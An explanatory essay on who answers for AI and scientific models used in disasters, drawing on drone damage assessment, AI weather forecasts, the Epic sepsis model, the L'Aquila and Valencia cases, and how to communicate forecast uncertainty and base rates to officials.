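In 2024, researchers at Texas A&M University used a machine learning model to label building damage in drone images after Hurricanes Debby and Helene. They know of no earlier use of such a system in a real disaster response. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes how they tested it. They trained eight models on images from six disasters and tested them on 4,092 buildings from four others. If both sets had included the same hurricane, a model could have done well by recognising that storm's debris, light and roofs, which would not help much in the next disaster.

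The best model had a *macro F1* score of 0.554, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.175. The score for each damage class is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision (*P*) is the share of the model's labels for that class that were right, and recall (*R*) is the share of buildings in that class that it found. Macro F1 is the average over the five classes. Rare classes count as much as common ones, so a model can't get a high score by labelling every building undamaged.

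The four test disasters included a wildfire and a tornado outbreak, neither of which was a hazard in the training data. A single score for all four doesn't show how well the model handles either hazard, so an agency that expects wildfires should ask for a separate wildfire score. All the images came from the United States. Houses in an old Mediterranean village have different materials, shapes and spacing, and the model might mistake an undamaged roof there for a broken one. A European agency would need a new test on local buildings.

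Field conditions can differ from test conditions even when the hazard and the buildings are familiar. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions*, describe how a drone team at Dekle Beach, Florida, after Hurricane Helene shrank its images before sending them because the wireless connection was weak. Each pixel then covered about 25 centimetres, compared with less than 2 centimetres at another site. The researchers judged the model's output invalid and withheld it. When they later ran the model on the full-size images, 82.6% of the buildings got a different label.

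They also found that the building outlines, which came from existing map data, didn't line up with the images. Correcting the alignment changed 39.1% of the labels. These percentages fit a total of 46 buildings, the number whose outlines the team corrected. They are a reason for caution, but they come from one small place and don't give a general error rate. A changed label also doesn't show which version was right.

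A good test result is reliable only if the labels used as correct answers are accurate. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, found 11 datasets for training damage models, all labeled by people looking at aerial images rather than by inspectors on the ground. The researchers compared drone and satellite labels for 15,814 buildings after three hurricanes. The labels differed for 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels showed significantly less damage. Without ground inspections, nobody could tell which labels were correct, and both sets could miss flood damage that isn't visible from above.

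After Hurricane Laura in 2020, people assessing drone images mislabelled damage in Lake Charles, Louisiana, and owners lost houses that builders could have repaired. A developer should therefore disclose who labelled the test data and what they could see.

### Weather beyond the record

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three AI weather models, two of them in two versions, on unprecedented heat, cold and wind. The models were trained on weather from 1979 to 2017. The researchers selected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke the earlier record for its location and month. For 2020 alone, they found about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, although a single heatwave could count many times.

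Most of the AI models beat HRES, a leading physics-based model, on temperature forecasts overall, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events for nearly all forecast periods. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, so a second one that an agency buys as a check may repeat the first one's errors.

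Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that this comparison is unfair. The AI models that Zhang's team tested give a single number and are trained to minimize the average squared error. The number that does this is the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 70% chance that tomorrow will reach 34°C and a 30% chance that it will reach 42°C. The mean is 36.4°C. If the local record is 40°C, a forecast of 36.4°C gives no sign of the 30% chance of breaking it. HRES instead simulates one physically possible course of the weather, which may reach the extreme.

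Wessel's team therefore compared systems that produce many possible forecasts, using land temperatures from 2022. In 39–45% of record heat cases, the actual temperature was higher than every forecast from the physics-based system, compared with 9–21% for two AI systems. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based system's rate to 9–16%, but the AI systems still did better on other measures.

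The choice of data for checking the forecasts also affected the results. When checked against 5,778 weather stations, the AI systems still missed fewer heat records than the uncorrected physics-based system, 50–52% compared with 62–63%. Their advantage varied by region, and for one AI system it almost disappeared for records in Australia and the rest of the southern hemisphere outside the tropics.

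The two studies tested different kinds of forecast, so both results can be correct for their own systems. Wessel's results cover only temperature in a single year, so they do not show that AI can predict record rainfall. A developer who claims to "beat physics-based models on extremes" should say which extremes, in which regions, against which version of the physics-based model and according to whose measurements. Outsiders can't always check such claims. Zhang told Physics World that some of the newest AI weather models, developed by big technology companies, are not publicly available.

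### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already seen the risk of adopting a tool before there is enough evidence that it works. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American maker of patient-record software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic kept the model's details proprietary and reported good accuracy from its own tests.

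In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an *external validation* of Epic's sepsis model, a test by people outside the company on patients whose data the company had not used. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, lower than earlier reports had suggested. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Tests at other hospitals gave values from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital could not have predicted from Epic's figures where in that range its own result would fall.

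Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest some reasons in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. One is that the model used antibiotic prescriptions to predict sepsis. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so the model could score well in a test by reflecting what staff already suspected. It may also have worked less well in hospitals with different patients.

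Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 from Epic's own tests. The old version, which ran unseen on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. When the new version caught a case, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

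The new version still needs careful local checks. The researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site, which required a threshold score of 14 at one site and 37 at another. A hospital that copied the higher threshold could miss many patients. At the thresholds the researchers used, only 13–26% of flagged patients developed sepsis.

An error rate also depends on what the developer counts. At the University of Michigan, about one in eight flagged patients developed sepsis at some point. But the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and only about one in 69 scores above the threshold was followed by sepsis within four hours. A nurse who has to respond to each alert would care more about the second figure.

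The tests also left out patients who already had sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, because Epic advised against using scores from that period. At Michigan, this exclusion removed 30% of the sepsis cases. It is reasonable if hospitals know about it, but a hospital that relied on the model in its emergency department would need another way to find those patients.

By August 2025, 95 organisations were using the second version, while more than 100 still used the first. Hospitals share the responsibility, since the outside tests were public. But Epic knew which customers still had the old version and could contact all of them. A developer with evidence that an older product performs badly should tell every customer directly and give a date for ending support.

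### What a silent trial can and cannot show

Running a model in the background, as the four health systems did with the old version, is also a good way to test a new tool. The tool receives live data and records its output, but decision-makers don't see the output. Afterwards, the agency compares it with what happened.

If doctors act on an alert, they may prevent organ failure, which makes the alert look like a false alarm. A silent trial avoids this problem because doctors don't see the alerts. This is less of a reason for a silent trial in Eddisford, since an evacuation doesn't change the height of a river. But the trial would still show how often gauges stop reporting, how late the forecasts arrive and how many false alarms to expect, without moving anyone out of their home.

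A trial shows much less about missed floods, because floods are rare. Eddisford may not have even one in a season, and a tool that misses half of all floods still has a one in eight chance of catching three in a row. The developer should therefore also test the tool on past floods, giving it only the data that was available at each moment. Records corrected afterwards would make the test too easy.

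If a crisis has already begun and the trial can't wait, the agency can start by having a person check every output. Manzini's team did this after Hurricanes Debby and Helene, inspecting the labels for all 415 buildings before emergency managers received them. Checking every label might not be possible for 40,000 buildings.

### Dividing the work among suppliers

Suppose Eddisford's developer adds a language model from another company to summarise forecasts for the mayor. That company can test the model's general abilities and disclose known weaknesses, such as a tendency to get numbers wrong in long documents. It should also say which languages it tested and when it will change the model. It can't test how well the model summarises Eddisford's river forecasts unless somebody gives it examples of them.

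The maker of the final tool is responsible for testing whether its summaries retain the stated probability of a flood, because the maker chose the language model for this job. A high score on a general exam would not show that they do.

The integrator is responsible for testing how the parts of the system work together. At Dekle Beach, the images, building outlines and damage model came from different sources. Each could have passed its own test, but the labels still changed when someone lined up the outlines with the images. Before the system goes live, an integrator should test all of it with late, missing and misaligned data, and report the results to the developer and the users.

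*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) examines the role of integrators in AI systems that advise governments on whether to go to war. It argues that when such a system fails, people tend to blame a design fault or a user's mistake and overlook the integrators, who connected it to the organisation. Integrators should join the project early, explain users' needs to developers and teach users how to question the output. They also need a plan for shutting the system down without causing failures elsewhere.

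One of Müller and colleagues' examples is the Battle of Midway in 1942. Japanese forces repeatedly used the same codeword for a location, which helped American codebreakers identify Midway as the target. Müller and colleagues blame poor integration, since better training could have taught the users to vary their codewords.

For some uses, developers cannot provide a meaningful error rate. If a government starts a war on a system's advice, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A developer can test whether the system counts tanks correctly in an image, but not whether it gives good advice about war. Developers should state this limit plainly, and their list of excluded uses should probably include advice about war.

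### "We could not foresee every use"

A supplier may answer a complaint by saying, with some truth, that it couldn't foresee what customers would do with its product. Thousands of organisations may build on a general-purpose model, and its supplier may never hear of most of them. Even careful users improvise in a disaster. The Texas researchers had not expected images as blurred as those from Dekle Beach.

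But they did know what kind of images the model had learned from and recognised that these were different. A supplier can describe what it tested without predicting every use. It can often build in a check as well, such as making a damage model reject images below a certain resolution. Such a check is harder to build for a language model, because no single number measures how far a request is from the test data. The supplier can still list the tasks it tested and say that customers must test any others themselves.

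The defence also weakens as the supplier learns more. A company that demonstrates its product to fire services can't claim it didn't expect one to use it, even if the small print excludes emergencies. After one customer reports a failure, the supplier can foresee the next one. The defence is much stronger if a customer hid its plans or ignored a clear warning about the use that caused the harm.

Developers can also protect themselves by setting scope conditions so narrow that every real emergency falls outside them. For example, a flood tool that requires all its gauges to work may be out of scope in most serious floods, because floodwater damages gauges. Before buying a tool, Eddisford should check whether its last three floods would have met the conditions. If none would have, the tool is unlikely to be in scope when the city needs it.

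### Updates and support during a crisis

A new version can change what a score means while the screen looks the same. If an update makes Eddisford's tool give 8% on nights when the old version would have given 12%, the city's 10% threshold will produce fewer warnings, even though nobody has changed it. The developer should therefore run both versions on the same past floods and show the city where they differ.

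During an emergency, the safest rule is to allow no updates except to fix a fault that endangers people, and to keep the previous version ready in case the fix fails. If the supplier runs the software on its own servers, the contract has to let the city refuse an update. But an epidemic can last for years, and SAPEA points out that changing conditions require frequent recalibration. In a long crisis, the developer can run the new version alongside the old one for a few days before anyone relies on it.

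Some changes are urgent because the results are hard to use. After Hurricane Debby, Manzini's team delivered map files that few people in the field could open, and the one specialist at the emergency operations centre was soon overloaded. By Hurricane Helene, the team had added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses. This made the results easier to use without changing the model that produced them.

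Support also has to cover the slow parts of the work. The model processed the 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, but the images typically took about a day to reach the researchers. A supplier that promises "results in minutes" should say what point it measures from. It should also say how many customers its staff can help at once, because one storm can hit several customers on the same night.

### How far current tools fall short

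SAPEA compared the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems with the tools that crisis agencies use or are trying out. The first two columns below summarise its findings, and the third lists what a buyer could request.

| Requirement | Gap in current crisis tools | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | No continuous risk assessment or monitoring after launch | A log of known failures, with dates and fixes |
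| Good, representative data | Training data often incomplete, biased or poorly documented | A list of places, hazards and groups in the data, and who labelled it |
| Transparency and explainability | Many models work in ways that outsiders can hardly inspect | Access for an independent tester |
| Human oversight | Inconsistent, or untested under stress | Results from an exercise with realistic time pressure |
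| Technical documentation | Often informal or secret, with no standard format | A complete file, with a confidential annex if necessary |
| Conformity assessment | Missing for most humanitarian and civil protection tools | An outside review before launch |

The comparison is an expert judgement, and SAPEA doesn't say how many tools have each gap. Its examples include damage assessment from satellite images and evacuation planning software, and some of these may not count as high-risk under the law. A gap in the table is therefore not necessarily a breach, but it can leave an agency without the information it needs.

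Agencies may not ask for that information unprompted. Manzini's team trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies to use the damage assessment system and explained its limits and the direction of its typical errors. The practitioners mainly wanted to know whether the results would fit their existing procedures. Only one of their questions was about how the researchers had evaluated the model. An agency can require every bidder to submit test results, so that it doesn't depend on someone asking for them.

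## What researchers and scientific advisers answer for

A supplier's contract doesn't cover everyone whose research or advice is used in the control room. A hydrologist may have published the method that Eddisford's flood tool uses years before the supplier existed. A university team may run its own river model for the city during storms, and a professor may sit beside the mayor and explain what the forecast means. These people control different things, so they have different duties.

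### Publishing, running and advising

A researcher who publishes a method is responsible for the claims she makes about it. She should report the data, the tests and the cases where the method failed, and say whether it is ready for use. Journal editors, colleagues and her university can ask her to justify her claims and her reporting, but they can't reasonably expect her to monitor everyone who downloads her code.

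A researcher takes on more responsibility when she learns that her method is being misused dangerously. Suppose she developed it for slow lowland rivers, and a mountain town writes to say it is using the method. She should reply that nobody has tested it on flash floods and add a warning to the paper and the code. If the town keeps using it, she should tell the regional flood authority. She cannot stop the town, and after a clear warning most of the responsibility passes to the officials who ignored it.

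A researcher who runs a model for an agency takes on most of a developer's duties. She has to check the incoming data and withhold results she doesn't trust, as Manzini's team did with the blurred images from Dekle Beach. Calling the work "experimental" is a poor excuse once officials are moving people because of it. University projects also end more often than commercial ones. If the grant runs out in June and the floods come in October, the team should tell the city well before June that the project is ending.

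An adviser explains to officials what a result means for their decision. She answers for the accuracy of that explanation, for the assumptions behind it and for admitting when the evidence can't settle the question. She should not offer reassurance that the evidence doesn't support, even if an official wants it for a good reason, such as preventing panic. If an official later misreports her advice, she should correct the error.

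One person may do all of this work in the same week. A professor advising a mayor may have built the model she is explaining, and may be slow to see its faults. She should disclose that she built it, and the city should have a second expert to consult.

### Research models in the COVID-19 pandemic

In the first year of COVID-19, researchers published hundreds of models meant to diagnose the disease or predict which patients would become severely ill. Laure Wynants and colleagues kept a running review of them, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, first published in 2020. By early 2021 it covered 232 models. The reviewers considered only two promising, and wanted both tested further before hospitals relied on them.

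Michael Roberts and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result for chest X-rays and CT scans in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*. They began with more than 2,000 papers from 2020, closely examined the 62 that passed a basic quality check, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some researchers had compared X-rays of adults with COVID-19 to X-rays of small children without it, so a model could score well by telling adults from children. Others had used public collections that contained copies of one another's images, so the same scan could appear in both training and testing.

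Both reviews assessed published papers and didn't examine how many hospitals used the models or whether any patient came to harm. The models are also old, and current ones may read scans much better. But the faults lay in the studies' design, so a more powerful model trained on the same images could have learned the same shortcut.

In an emergency, researchers can fairly defend publishing an imperfect model as a research result, because sharing it early lets others find its faults. That doesn't excuse a paper that recommends the model to doctors before anyone has tested it on patients from another hospital.

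### L'Aquila: from the meeting to the final ruling

The best-known trial of scientific advisers followed a 2009 earthquake in central Italy. Courts had to decide how responsible experts are for what an official tells the public, though the case did not involve AI.

Small tremors had shaken the city of L'Aquila for months. A former laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, claimed he could predict earthquakes from radon gas, and his statements alarmed residents. Guido Bertolaso, then head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, responded by calling a meeting of experts in L'Aquila on 31 March. Those present included Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, and six scientists and engineers, among them Enzo Boschi, president of Italy's geophysics institute (INGV). According to the minutes, Boschi called a major earthquake unlikely in the short term but said nobody could rule one out.

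De Bernardinis gave the public a much simpler message. According to DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial*, he said there was "no danger" because the small shocks were relieving the pressure underground. He said this in a television interview recorded shortly before the meeting but broadcast afterwards.

Seismologists do not accept that small shocks make a large one less likely by releasing energy. An earthquake's energy grows about 32-fold with each whole step in magnitude, so it would take roughly 2,800 magnitude 4 shocks to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3. A swarm of tremors can make a large earthquake somewhat more likely for a while, although the chance usually stays small. In a hypothetical case where tremors raise the chance of a destructive earthquake in a given week from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, an adviser can't honestly say either that one will happen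 or that there is no danger.

In the early hours of 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that De Bernardinis's words had persuaded residents to sleep indoors that night, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*. They charged all seven men with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths. The judgment of the Tribunale di L'Aquila (the local trial court) records the charge as negligent cooperation, which treated the seven as a group whose members had failed together.

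In October 2012 the trial judge, Marco Billi, convicted all of them and sentenced each to six years in prison. He wrote that they had taken a "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" that Bertolaso had ordered, Physics World reported.

On 10 November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six experts. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but reduced his sentence to a suspended two years. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the court acquitted him over 16 of the 29 deaths and convicted him over the other 13. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, confirmed both results on 20 November 2015. Bertolaso was tried separately, after prosecutors had twice asked to drop the case. The Italian news agency AGI (2016) reported his acquittal on 30 September 2016.

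### Why the courts treated the official differently

The appeal judges saw the 31 March meeting as a private discussion among experts. They held that it did not satisfy the legal criteria for a session of Italy's Major Risks Commission, the state's official advisory body on disasters. This weakened the case against the six, because the charge depended on treating their discussion as part of an official message to the city.

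The Court of Cassation published its reasons in March 2016. Cavallo (2016) quotes the central passages in *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello*, a commentary that welcomes the acquittals. The court accused the trial judge of confusing seeking knowledge with giving information. It held that experts must be free to explore ideas among themselves, and that a scientist's social responsibility begins when the work becomes public.

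De Bernardinis was in a different position because of his office. The court held that informing people about a danger is part of a civil protection body's job of protecting them, so its statements must be scientifically correct, clear and unambiguous. An official with that duty must meet the same standard in a television interview.

The prosecution also had to prove that his words had changed what people did. Some residents who usually left their homes after a tremor stayed inside that night, and their relatives said this was because of the reassurance. The courts accepted this for 13 deaths. For the others, the appeal judges were not convinced beyond reasonable doubt. Cavallo objects that a link based on probability should never be enough to convict, but hardly any conviction could meet that standard, since nobody can be certain why another person stayed inside.

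De Bernardinis answered for his statement, and the courts also held the Italian state financially liable because it had failed to supervise him. Families could therefore claim against an organisation as well as an individual, much as they could if an organisation deploying AI answered for its staff.

### Two readings of the verdicts

Many scientists saw the 2012 convictions as an attack on science and the acquittals as a rescue. In a statement published by the news site Blitz Quotidiano after the convictions, INGV asked which scientist would want to express an opinion knowing that it could lead to prison. INGV was hardly neutral, since Boschi had been its president, but its worry is reasonable. Experts who could be imprisoned for a mistaken opinion may decline to attend meetings, or hedge so heavily that officials learn nothing.

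The prosecutor and many of the bereaved thought the acquittals let off people who shared the blame. Romolo Como, the prosecutor in the appeal, said he had expected lighter sentences but not a ruling that put all the blame on De Bernardinis and civil protection. A lawyer for some of the families, quoted in another Blitz Quotidiano report, called De Bernardinis the only scapegoat. On this view, the case was never about failing to predict an earthquake. *Scienza, etica e responsabilità sociale dello scienziato*, written before the trial judge had published his reasons, describes the accusation as bowing to outside pressure when assessing the risk.

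According to *Updated*, a news report on the appeal, Como complained that one of the experts at the meeting had asked the others about the idea that small shocks discharge energy, and that nobody replied. If so, the experts left a false idea uncorrected in front of the official who was speaking for them.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of responsibility. The courts decided whether the experts had committed a crime, and there are good reasons not to imprison people for what they fail to say in a discussion. But an adviser can still have a professional duty to speak. The Court of Cassation's rule works well for a scientist testing ideas with colleagues, but less well for an adviser who knows that an official is about to cite "the scientific community" on television.

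The experts could not have prevented an interview that De Bernardinis had already recorded, but any of them who saw the broadcast had several days to contradict it. A short public correction would have taken little effort, and a professional body could reasonably ask why an adviser who knew of the error didn't make one. A criminal court would need much stronger evidence about what each person knew and what a correction would have changed before asking the same question.

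### The late alert in Valencia

A Spanish investigation concerns the opposite problem, a warning that came too late. On 29 October 2024, floods in the province of Valencia killed 234 people. The regional government sent its mass alert to mobile phones at 20:11, after the Poyo ravine had overflowed. The mayor of Benetússer, where 11 people died, told the judge that the town's streets were already under a metre and a half of water by then, according to Europa Press' *La alcaldesa de Benetússer afirma a la jueza de la dana*. This case isn't about AI either, as the judge is investigating what officials knew and did.

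Experts had given warnings, including a red alert from the state weather agency that had been in force since 7:36 that morning. Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister in charge of emergencies, told the court that technicians were responsible for writing and sending the phone message. But RTVE's *La jueza de la dana pide al Tribunal Superior de Justicia valenciano* (2026) reports that a recording from the coordination centre shows her dictating details for it. The judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, concluded that the footage disproved the claim that the message was purely a technical matter.

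Ballester (2026), in *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón*, writes that a senior emergency official, testifying about the cause of the delay, pointed to a debate about ordering people to stay indoors and to arguments over wording. An early draft of the alert contained such an order, but the version that reached people's phones only advised them to avoid travelling.

Pradas also argued that she couldn't have been careless because she lacked information, especially about the sudden surge in the Poyo ravine, which she said nobody had reported to the coordination centre. In January 2026 the provincial court refused to close the case on that ground. Levante-EMV's *La Audiencia de Valencia rechaza el archivo definitivo de la causa* (2026) lists the evidence the court cited, including automatic river data, weather warnings and calls to the emergency number. The same judges again declined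 to put the head of the river basin authority under investigation.

This dispute matters to anyone who runs a model for an agency, because river data can be available on a screen without any of the decision-makers having looked at it. A scientist who sees a dangerous reading should phone a named person and get an answer, since publishing the number doesn't ensure that anyone has understood it. This is a sensible professional rule, but the Valencia courts have not made it a legal duty for scientists.

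The investigation has stayed focused on the regional officials responsible for warning the public. In October 2026, Ruiz Tobarra wrote that there were clear indications that Pradas and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, could have prevented some deaths in the district of La Torre. The following month, the judge declined to open speculative inquiries into local mayors, who had no legal duty to guarantee public safety in that emergency, according to Marco (2026) in *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida*.

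She had also wanted to investigate Carlos Mazón, the regional president at the time. Levante-EMV's *La jueza de la dana de València pide investigar a Mazón* (2026) describes her view that there was a chain of negligence from Argüeso to Pradas to Mazón, in which each superior should have supervised the person below. The region's high court unanimously refused in March 2026 and confirmed its refusal in April. It found no solid evidence that Mazón had directly taken part in the decision about the alert, and held that his office alone did not make him criminally responsible for citizens' safety.

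By early December 2026, Pradas and Argüeso were still the only people under investigation, and no court had found either guilty. The judge has extended the inquiry until April 2027, and Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026) notes that it could run longer. The judge still has to examine each death and establish whether a different decision would have prevented it.

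The case is of practical interest to advisers because someone manipulated and leaked a recording of a call between a weather agency official and an emergency technician. Pradas denies any part in it and points to the president's office, according to Europa Press' *Pradas niega haber pedido la grabación del audio de la dana manipulado*. A scientist who gives advice by phone should write down the time and the main points straight afterwards and, if the law allows it, keep a copy outside the agency's control.

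### Where advice ends and deciding begins

In both cases the courts focused on people with a duty to warn the public. This fits the popular rule that advisers should say what is likely and leave officials to decide what to do. The rule keeps political choices, such as Eddisford's alert threshold, with elected officials. It also protects the science, because an adviser who worries about panic or the cost of an evacuation may slant the facts to get the decision she prefers.

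The philosopher Richard Rudner gave a classic argument against this separation in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a scientist should want more evidence before calling a drug safe than before calling a batch of belt buckles sound. Rudner concluded that value judgements are part of the scientist's own work.

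Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, because they can state a probability and let someone else act on it. Eddisford already works this way. The screen shows a probability, and the council's threshold is 10%. But the hydrologist still has to make some choices.

Suppose she doesn't know how wet the ground is upstream. Her model gives a 7% chance of a flood if the ground is fairly dry and 14% if it is soaked. If she treats the two conditions as equally likely, the overall chance is 10.5%, just above the threshold. If she puts the probability of dry ground at 60%, the overall chance is 9.8%, just below it. Both weightings might be defensible. If she reports only the final figure, her opinion about the soil determines whether the tool advises 5,000 people to leave.

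Assumptions can matter even more when no later event will show whether they were right. SAPEA points out that forecasters can compare a weather forecast with the weather, but questions about vulnerability or resilience depend on context and are harder to check. For example, an adviser who ranks districts by vulnerability has to decide whether age counts for more than poverty, and a later flood won't settle whether she chose correctly.

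The rule that advisers only inform rightly leaves the final choice to the decision-maker, but advisers still make choices of their own. The hydrologist should tell the mayor that the answer depends on the soil and give both figures. The mayor can then decide which risk to take, and she answers for that decision. The hydrologist answers for finding the assumption that mattered and for giving honest figures. She can't list every assumption in a model during a storm, so she has to pick the few that could change the decision. Other experts should be able to examine that selection afterwards.

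There isn't always time for this conversation, so the council can settle some questions in advance, for example by instructing the hydrologist to assume wet ground whenever soil data is missing. Like setting the threshold, this is a political choice, because the extra caution will cause more false alarms.

An adviser may also say what she would do, if the mayor asks. She should keep this separate from the forecast, for example by saying, "The chance is between 7% and 14%, and I would evacuate." Refusing could leave an inexperienced mayor without help she needs. But the mayor can't later claim she merely followed the science, because the forecast didn't include an order to evacuate.

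The hydrologist is in the hardest position when the mayor wants to say on the radio that there is no danger. She should refuse to support the statement and offer an accurate one instead. If the mayor says it anyway, she should correct it in public, though she could lose her job for it. Her contract should therefore give her the right to make such corrections, and Eddisford should add that clause before the flood season, while nobody is asking her to keep quiet.

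## Communicating uncertainty without causing over-trust or under-trust

A hydrologist can explain to a mayor by phone that a forecast depends on how wet the ground is, but on many nights the mayor gets only a line of text that the duty officer reads from the screen. The wording of that line can lead her to rely on a poor forecast or dismiss a good one. Explaining how the model works doesn't necessarily help. According to SAPEA, overconfidence arises when users don't understand whether a model suits the task, how reliable its output is, and whether they can still change or reverse the action it suggests.

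### What a message should contain

A message to an official should cover five points:

- **The probability, or a range, for a clearly described event.** A "15% chance of flooding" could mean wet cellars or a river coming over the embankment. A "15% chance that the river tops the embankment this afternoon" is much harder to misread.
- **The age of the data and any gaps.** A forecast issued at 02:00 may depend on readings from 23:30, before the heaviest rain.
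- **Whether the case is within the scope conditions.** The mayor can't be expected to remember that the developer tested Eddisford's tool only up to a river level of 6.2 metres.
- **What would change the result.** If the next forecast or one phone call to a farmer upstream could settle the matter, she should know that.
- **When not to use it.** The message should name the event that would make the forecast unusable, such as a second gauge going silent.

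SAPEA's working group also wants response teams to have an explicit way to overrule a recommendation, so the message should include the name or number of someone who can do it.

The developer's engineers are poor judges of whether a message is clear. Writing about American weather forecasts, the National Academies observed that a format that works for the scientists who create it may not work for less specialised users. Eddisford should therefore test its messages on duty officers and the mayor.

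A mayor who has just woken up can't absorb a page of caveats. The briefing should start with the recommended action and the probability, then mention only the missing information that could change the decision. A gauge that has stopped reporting should be noted in the log instead if its data would only move the forecast from 40% to 38%.

### Uncertainty about the flood and doubt about the model

Suppose Eddisford's screen shows a 12% chance of flooding on two different nights. On the first night, every gauge is working and the river should peak at 5 metres, well within the tested range. Nobody knows whether it will flood, but there are good grounds for thinking that about 12 in 100 such nights end in a flood. On the second night, the river is heading for 6.8 metres, higher than anything in the test data, so both the flood and the 12% are uncertain.

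On the first night, the mayor can compare 12% with the city's 10% threshold and act. On the second night that comparison means much less, so she needs other evidence, such as a second model or the hydrologist's opinion. If she has no time to get it, she may reasonably evacuate at a lower threshold than usual.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) similarly distinguish uncertainty about the future from uncertainty about facts that people could know but don't, such as the water level at a broken gauge. They call doubts about the quality of the evidence behind a number *indirect uncertainty*, and they call for more research on how people respond to it. There is therefore less evidence on how to express doubt about a model than on how to express a probability.

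Many products combine different kinds of uncertainty into one "confidence" figure. "Confidence: 60%" could mean a 60% chance of a flood, a 60% chance that the model has chosen the right category, or a rating of the data. Longo describes the same problem in systems that use drones to assess casualties. The operator sees a category and a single score for each person. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone can all cause errors, but the score doesn't show which of them is affecting the reading. Rescuers who see only "62%" can do little except approve or refuse the assessment, whereas they might fly the drone closer or send a medic if they knew that dirt was the problem.

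### What an alert means when the event is rare

A dispatch centre might use software to flag emergency calls in which the patient may be in cardiac arrest. If the software flags 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of other calls, a dispatcher could easily mistake the 90% for the probability that a flagged call is a cardiac arrest.

The true figure also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common cardiac arrest is among all calls. Suppose it is 2%. Of 10,000 calls, 200 are cardiac arrests, and the software flags 180 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,800 calls, which is 490. In total there are 670 flags, and 180 of them are correct:

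180 / (180 + 490) ≈ 27%

Nearly three out of four flags are therefore false alarms, even though the software performs as its developer claims. The 90% is the share of cardiac arrests that the software flags, but the dispatcher needs to know how likely a flagged patient is to be in cardiac arrest.

The flag is still useful because it raises the probability of cardiac arrest from 2% to 27%. Among the 9,330 calls without a flag, only 20 are cardiac arrests, or about 0.2%. A dispatcher who treats every flag as a near certainty trusts the software too much, and one who ignores flags after a run of false alarms probably trusts it too little. Both might do better if the screen showed "about 1 in 4 flagged calls here is a cardiac arrest".

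The word "here" matters because the base rate varies between centres and over time. At a centre where only 0.5% of calls are cardiac arrests, about 8% of the calls flagged by the same software would be cardiac arrests. If a heatwave raised the rate to 6%, about 53% of flagged calls would be. A developer that prints one figure in the manual for every customer will mislead many of them, and a figure that was correct in spring may be wrong during the crisis.

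### When 5% means 12%

A probability can also be wrong because the model is badly calibrated. Suppose that when Eddisford's tool gives a 5% chance of a flood, floods follow 12% of the time. Because 5% is below the city's 10% threshold for evacuation, the mayor tells people to stay. If the tool had shown 12%, she would have told them to evacuate under the same rule.

By the city's own figures, an evacuation costs €4 million and would avert a loss of €40 million if a flood came. Over 100 such nights, the city expects five floods, so leaving everyone in place looks cheaper, at €200 million in losses compared with €400 million for evacuating each time. But 12 floods come, and the loss is €480 million. The council chose a sensible threshold and the mayor followed it, so the developer has to explain why the estimate was too low.

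If 5% flood forecasts were well calibrated, 100 independent ones would be followed by 12 floods less than once in 200 times. Only the developer is likely to have enough forecasts to notice that they are too low. Once it has found the error, it can make the tool display 12% whenever the model's raw output is 5%. Until then, the city could use a lower threshold for the raw figure, but it must restore the old threshold once the tool is fixed, or it will correct the same error twice.

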